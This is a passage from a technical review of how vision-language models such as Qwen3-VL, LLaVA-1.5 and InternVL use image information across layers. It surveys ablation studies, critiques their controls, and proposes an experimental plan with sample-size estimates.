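A clearly positive $R$ means that each path can at least partly replace the other. For natural recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B, the normal accuracy is 97.9 percent. Accuracy is 99.3 percent when only the path from the image to the last position is cut, and 95.2 percent when only the path from the image to the question is cut. If blocking both paths reduced accuracy to the black-image level of 9.6 percent, $R$ would be 87 points. If accuracy stayed high with both blocked, the obvious next step would be to test the special tokens, which a third cut could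 block from attending to the image.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a similar approach for finding backup components in text-only models. The method removes a known set of important components and then tests which others have become more important. In a VLM, a researcher could block the last position from attending to the image in every layer and then run a layer sweep on the edges from the image to the question. Comparing the results with those from the same sweep without the block would show in which layers the question tokens collect the information that replaces the direct path.

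## How task, answer format and model change the result

Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B uses different paths to name an object and to say where it is. The depth at which the image matters can also change with the question, the answer format, the way a model takes in images and the score used. A layer profile measured for one combination of these may not hold for another.

### Direct answers and step-by-step answers

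*Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared two answer formats in Qwen2.5-VL-32B on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. The model answered questions such as how many objects were blue, either giving only the answer or first reasoning in up to 120 words. The researchers blocked attention from the reply tokens to the image in every layer, but let the question tokens attend to it as usual.

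Direct answers lost little accuracy, which suggests that the information the model needed had already reached the question tokens. Step-by-step answers lost more. The instruction to reason did not cause this loss by itself, because the loss did not appear when the prompt asked for reasoning but the researchers started the reply with "Answer:" to make the model answer at once.

The researchers used a two-turn conversation to find out when a step-by-step answer stops needing the image. The first turn established which quarter of the picture contained, for example, the only red triangle. In the second, they asked how many blue objects were in the same quarter, which depended on the colours of the two other objects there. In each reply, they marked the point just before the model wrote the first of these colours and the point where it had written enough to settle the count. The table gives the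 loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the block began at each point.

| Could the question tokens attend to the image? | Block begins before the colours | Block begins after the colours |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| No | 29.0 | 1.4 |

The percentages are consistent with net losses of 16 out of 96 answers and 27 out of 93 before the colours, and 0 out of 85 and 1 out of 72 after them. If every changed answer went from right to wrong, the 95 percent intervals for the two losses before the colours would be roughly 9 to 24 and 20 to 38 percentage points. Even with no net loss in 85 answers, the true loss could be up to about 3.5 points.

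The later point is also nearer the end of the reply, when less can go wrong, so Osaka and colleagues do not claim that writing the colours caused the difference. They also compared replies at the same length, blocking access to the image after 64 tokens. When the question tokens could still attend to the image, all 42 correct answers stayed correct among replies that had already stated enough. Among replies that had stated nothing useful, correct answers fell from 27 to 23. They fell from 62 to 29 when the question tokens could not attend to the image either. Slower replies may belong to harder pictures, but the results fit the first comparison.

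Blocking the image from the start of the reply also did little harm when the prompt for a single counting question listed every object with its attributes, including colour. The same list without the colours did not prevent the loss, and neither did unrelated text of the same length. The model can therefore still reason and count with the image blocked, so the loss without the list must come mainly from missing information about the image.

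The researchers also swapped the image's stored keys and values for those of a recoloured picture with a different correct count. The swap made the model give the other picture's answer more often, but only when done before the model had written the colours. Swapping in keys and values from a picture with one recoloured object in an irrelevant quarter lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, with a bootstrap interval from −2.3 to 4.6, so mixing stored states from two pictures probably does little harm by itself.

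Ghosh and colleagues suggested that models need the image for longer when answers are longer because they may use it again for each word. In this task, the model seems to stop needing the image once the relevant attributes are in the text, even if the reply continues. The need for the image also depends on the question. On photographs from GQA, blocking the image during step-by-step replies did little harm even without a description, as long as the question tokens could attend to the image.

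Results from a second model, InternVL3-14B, only partly agree. Direct answers again depended on the question tokens' access to the image, and step-by-step answers also depended on access during the reply. But in the two-turn task, supplied descriptions made little difference, and blocking the question tokens' access mattered only when access was also blocked from the start of the reply.

An earlier version of the study conflicts with the finding for direct answers. It reported that when InternVL3-14B counted colours in a direct answer, its generated tokens needed access to the image up to layer 36 of 48. In the later experiments, blocking this access for either the answer tokens or the fixed tokens just before them did little harm. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the earlier mask covered more positions than described.

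### Different questions need different layers

Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaVSkip*, measured how much LLaVA-1.5 needs each attention block and each MLP to process vision tokens. They let the vision tokens skip one of these modules at a time and calculated a necessity score:

$$s_\ell^c(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,P_{-(\ell,c)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

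This score resembles the contribution score of Yuan and colleagues but treats each module separately. $x$ is the image and question, $y$ is the correct answer with $T$ tokens, and $c$ is the type of module skipped in layer $\ell$. The score is an average over the answer's tokens, and for each one the model is given the correct earlier tokens.

On POPE, the object-presence test, the scores were low in most layers, with a few narrow peaks, including one for attention at layer 11 (counting from 0). On TextVQA, they were high over a wider range of layers. In layer 0, attention scored high on all the benchmarks shown, while the MLP scored fairly low.

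But the scores for attention blocks and MLPs are not directly comparable. When vision tokens skip an MLP, they miss one update, but text tokens can still attend to them. When they skip an attention block, text tokens also lose access to them in that layer. The attention score therefore combines two effects, and in layer 0 it may partly reflect the missing attention sink that Fan and colleagues found there. Merging the attention onto one vision token would test this.

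Results also differ between individual questions. Sun and colleagues represented each training example by 64 scores, one per module, and found that examples from the same data source tended to cluster. They link this to the type of task. But the sources in LLaVA's training data also differ in answer format, from single words to long conversations. Because the score averages over the answer's tokens, some of the clustering may come from the format.

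Their method for saving computation tests more directly whether the best layers to skip differ between inputs. Small added networks, called routers, use the text tokens' states to select which modules the vision tokens skip, while the original model stays fixed. On average, the vision tokens skipped 62.2 percent of modules on POPE but only 36.1 percent on TextVQA. When the researchers kept each input's number of skipped modules but chose the modules from one fixed ranking, average performance on five benchmarks fell from 100.2 to 98.7 percent of the original model's.

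Some of that difference could come from training, because the researchers rewarded the routers for correct answers but did not optimise the fixed ranking that way. In a fairer comparison, from an earlier stage of training, routers trained by the same method retained 99.3 percent of performance when they learned from scores specific to each input and 98.5 percent when they learned from shared scores. Adapting to the input seems to help, but a fixed choice of layers already works for most questions.

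The same intervention can affect accuracy differently on benchmarks that seem to test the same ability. Sun and colleagues removed the vision tokens from the last 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9 to 27.7 percent on ChartQA and from 83.1 to 37.6 percent on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, but only from 96.1 to 94.3 percent on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. All three require reading text, and removing vision tokens from late layers usually makes models fail at that. The DocVQA result is therefore surprising, and someone should repeat the experiment before trying to explain it.

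In the earlier version of their study, Osaka and colleagues made a tighter comparison by keeping the pictures and the operation the same and changing only the attribute in the question. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects by colour, shape or angle. When answering step by step, the model needed access to the image up to layer 52 of 64 to stay within five points of its full accuracy on colour, but only up to layer 44 on shape. A layer profile for angle would have meant little, because the intact model's direct answers were right 22 percent of the time, and guessing among the five options would give 20 percent.

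### What "skip layer 3" means in different models

The same instruction can remove different things depending on how the image enters the model.

| Type of model | How the image enters | What skipping layer 3 removes |
|---|---|---|
| Single insertion (LLaVA-1.5, Phi-4, InternVL3.5) | Vision tokens enter before the first layer | One update of the vision tokens |
| Multi-layer injection (Qwen3-VL) | Vision tokens enter before the first layer, and layers 0 to 2 receive further encoder features | One update, and possibly the last injected features if the layers are counted from 1 |
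| Cross-attention (Llama-3.2-Vision) | Text tokens read the encoder's output in special layers | One reading of the image if layer 3 has cross-attention, otherwise no visual computation |
| Trained on both from the start (Chameleon) | Image and text tokens share one sequence throughout training | One update by weights that learned from images from the beginning |

For multi-layer injection, the update of the vision tokens has an extra term:

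$$V^\ell = V^{\ell-1} + g_\ell(V^{\ell-1}) + e_\ell$$

Here $e_\ell$ stands for features from an intermediate or late layer of the image encoder. In Qwen3-VL these come from encoder blocks 8, 16 and 24, and the model adds them at language-model layers 0, 1 and 2. An experimenter who skips layer 2 can drop only $g_2$ or both $g_2$ and $e_2$. Dropping both removes new information from the encoder as well as processing by the language model. Delayed insertion raises the same problem, because the experimenter has to decide whether to add the three sets of features later or leave them out.

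Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the layers that handle text in images. They painted out the text in photographs and recorded how the hidden states changed at each layer. Principal component analysis then gave the directions $p_1, p_2, \dots$ along which these changes varied most. To test a layer, they removed the first $N$ directions from the states of all tokens:

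$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N}(h \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

This intervention affects both vision and text tokens, so it does not show which of the two carry the information. The table gives the layer where text-reading accuracy drops most and the size of that drop in percentage points. The researchers learned the directions from the first dataset, which contains everyday scenes, and applied them to all three datasets.

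| Model | Image enters | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) | At several layers | Layer 18, 69.6 | Layer 30, 30.8 | Layer 4, 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (28 layers) | At several layers | Layer 26, 62.4 | Layer 26, 20.0 | Layer 26, 72.0 |
| Phi-4 (32 layers) | Once | Layer 8, 44.3 | Layer 1, 4.0 | Layer 10, 18.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B (36 layers) | Once | Layer 2, 75.3 | Layer 2, 69.0 | Layer 17, 29.0 |

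Steinberg and Gal conclude that architecture determines the general depth at which models process text. They suggest that models with a single feature insertion must process text early, whereas Qwen3-VL does so in its middle layers because its first layers are still combining the injected features. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B, Phi-4 and InternVL on everyday scenes fit this explanation.

The other results make that explanation doubtful. Changing the dataset moves Qwen3-VL-4B's peak from layer 4 to layer 30, which is more than the gap between any two models in the first column. Qwen3-VL-2B has its largest drop near the end of the model on all three datasets, although Steinberg and Gal also describe a broad sensitive region from layer 8 to 15. Each peak is the largest drop among about 30 layers, so chance can affect where it falls, particularly when the drop is only four points. The models also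 differ in their training and encoders, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of how the image enters. That would require two versions of one model, trained on the same data with and without injection at later layers.

Cross-attention models have no vision-token updates to skip, so Osaka and colleagues blocked cross-attention in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision instead. They found that step-by-step answers again did not need access to the image in every layer and at every word. They could not compare these with direct answers because the model did not reliably follow the required answer format. The difference between formats seen in Qwen2.5-VL therefore remains untested in this kind of model.

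Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Narrow Gate* that models trained from the start on both images and text, to generate both, tend to pass visual information to the text through one special token after the image. Models adapted from a language model spread this transfer over many vision tokens. An experimenter who freezes only the vision tokens at one layer of a model that relies on the special token would leave that token's updates intact, and might wrongly conclude that the layer does nothing for vision.

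### Separating a specific effect from general damage

A drop in text-reading accuracy is weak evidence about how a model reads text if the intervention makes the model answer every kind of question badly. This problem occurs in InternVL3.5-4B. Steinberg and Gal measured how removing the text directions affected counting, spatial questions and general questions about photographs. The last three columns give accuracy in percent.

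| Directions removed | Drop in text reading (points) | Counting | Spatial | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.9 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| One, at layer 2 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 42.0 |
| Five, at layer 2 | 54.6 | 29.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Five, at layers 19 to 22 | 73.2 | 78.4 | 65.5 | 65.0 |

The researchers infer that reading text and general vision are closely coupled at layer 2, the model's supposed bottleneck for text. But the model scored only 4 percent on spatial questions, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. Removing the directions at layers 19 to 22 hurt text reading more and hardly affected the other tasks. If the reported figure of 73.2 is right, the more text-specific region of InternVL lies in the middle of the model, close to the region in Qwen3-VL-4B. But the figure may be a misprint, because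 the researchers treat these layers as a control and describe the drops there as moderate.

The control directions came from painting out random areas without text. Removing them lowered text reading by only 0.1 points, so artefacts of the painting are an unlikely cause. But the first control direction accounted for just 12.3 percent of the variation in the recorded changes, compared with 72.9 percent for the text direction. A stronger control would remove directions that take away as much of the hidden state as the text direction does.

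In a related test on Qwen3-VL-4B, switching off the 93 attention heads that favoured text regions lowered text reading by 8.2 points and raised counting accuracy by 5.0. Switching off 93 random heads lowered text reading by 2.1 points and counting accuracy by 6.8, so the first result does not look like the usual damage from losing that many heads.

*FLIP* (Juanico and Atienza, ICML 2026) proposes a stricter test. The researchers set a minimum value for each number in the final hidden state, after normalisation and just before the model calculates its output scores, and varied the strength of the change. On a task that required finding and counting objects, the model found more of the objects and made smaller counting errors when the change was moderate. A weak change had no effect, and a strong one worsened performance.

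Juanico and Atienza count the effect as task-specific only if it shows this pattern of three ranges, improves a measure of visual accuracy along with the task score, depends on coherent features in the hidden state, and does not appear on a control task. The control task, which involved left-right questions about a single pair of objects, showed no such improvement. The same kind of intervention on the raw output of the decoder layers also produced no such improvement.

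Recall and the count are less independent than they seem. If the model normally counts too few objects, listing more would improve both, even if some were invented, because recall does not penalise invented objects. The control would not detect this, since a longer list does not help with a question about a fixed pair. Measuring precision would, because invented objects lower precision.

The kinds of errors a model makes can also help explain a result. In the two-turn task of Osaka and colleagues, when the question tokens could not attend to the image and the reply lost access to it within its first 32 tokens, every answer in one set was "0". At a later cutoff in another set, 43 of 67 errors stated that only the object from the first turn was present. The model was still reasoning fluently but had lost track of particular objects, which is different from producing no usable answer.

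The accuracy threshold used to read a layer profile can change the result for the same model. Osaka and colleagues looked for the layer after which the image is no longer needed. For step-by-step colour counting, this was layer 52 when accuracy had to stay within five points of the intact step-by-step answers, and layer 43 when it had to stay within five points of the direct answers. For shape counting in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same two rules gave layers 19 and 5. A claim that the image is unnecessary after some layer therefore needs to specify what accuracy must be preserved.

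### A plan for testing the first eight layers

To test whether the first eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B matter to vision tokens, an experimenter can compute the vision tokens' states separately, because vision tokens in this model never attend to the question. The experimenter then combines these states with text states from another run before the ninth layer and runs the remaining layers normally. The text keeps its original position numbers throughout.

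| Condition | Vision states entering layer 9 | Text states entering layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Fully updated | From the normal run |
| Raw image | Straight from the connector | From the normal run |
| Average update | From the connector, plus the average change over layers 1 to 8 in other photographs | From the normal run |
| Wrong early image | Fully updated | From a run on an unrelated photograph |
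| Raw and wrong | Straight from the connector | From a run on an unrelated photograph |
| Blocked text | Fully updated | From a run in which text cannot attend to the image |
| No image | None | From a text-only prompt |

The normalised score is 1 for the intact run and 0 for the text-only run. In the next table, "high" means the whole confidence interval lies above 0.90, and "low" means the whole interval lies below 0.90.

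| Hypothesis | Raw image | Average update | Wrong early image | Raw and wrong | Blocked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer needs nothing from the image in layers 1 to 8 | High | High | High | High | High |
| The text needs only somewhere to put its attention | High | High | High | High | Low |
| Later layers need a constant added to the vision states | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Later layers need processing specific to this image | Low | Low | High | Low | High |
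| The text must read this image in layers 1 to 8 | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Early reading and updated vision states can replace each other | High | High | High | Low | High |

More than one hypothesis may be true, in which case the score would show a mixture of these patterns. In the raw-image condition, the text states come from a normal run, so they may already contain information from the updated vision tokens. Freezing the vision tokens in layers 1 to 8 while the text can still attend to them would show whether early reading depends on the updates.

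Several controls should accompany the main conditions:

- Separate and rejoin the states of the normal run. The answers should be identical. Osaka and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing an image's stored states with a fresh copy of the same states, and all 59 replies stayed the same.
- Use two unrelated photographs for each question and record how often the answer fits the unrelated photograph.
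- Ask an unrelated question, such as the capital of France, to detect general damage.
- Repeat the test on layers 9 to 16, which earlier experiments found to be important. If nothing changes there, the test is too weak to support a negative result for layers 1 to 8.
- Remove a quarter, half and three quarters of the update as well as all of it, to see whether the damage grows steadily or appears suddenly.

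The questions should cover object presence, spatial relations and reading text, preferably on the same photographs, with both one-word and step-by-step answers. The experimenter should report each combination of task and answer format separately, because an average could hide a failure in one of them. In longer replies, the generated tokens should also be blocked from attending to the image in layers 1 to 8, as the question tokens were. Otherwise, the image information withheld from the question tokens could still reach the answer through the generated tokens. The experimenter should record the logit difference as well as accuracy.

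For the sample size, let $d$ be the share of questions on which exactly one of two conditions gives the right answer, and $\delta$ the smallest loss that matters. If the true loss is zero, the number of questions needed to rule out a loss of $\delta$ is about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

For this model on GQA, a loss of 0.10 in the normalised score is about 2.3 points. With $d = 0.10$, a one-sided error rate of 2.5 percent ($z_\alpha = 1.96$) and a 90 percent chance of success ($z_\beta = 1.28$), the formula gives about 2,000 questions. Correcting for five comparisons raises this to about 2,800. Where the image adds only half as much accuracy as on GQA, the test needs four times as many questions. With 100 questions, the standard error alone would be about 3 points.

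These numbers assume independent questions. If several questions share a photograph, the experimenter should calculate the interval by resampling whole photographs with replacement, and may need more photographs. The experimenter should also calculate the average update and choose any settings using photographs outside the test set, because effects selected on the test questions tend to shrink on new ones. Repeating the plan on Qwen3-VL would require the raw image to include the features injected at layers 0 to 2. Otherwise, the test would also remove part of the encoder's output.

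Earlier results suggest some of the answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Hartman and colleagues found that skipping the first eight layers did great damage, so the raw-and-wrong condition will probably score low. Their test with an unrelated image suggests that the wrong early image will do less harm. The raw-image condition is the hardest to predict. A high score would mean that early reading can make up for the missing updates. If the score is low, the average-update condition would test whether later layers depend on the processing of this particular image or only on a constant shift.
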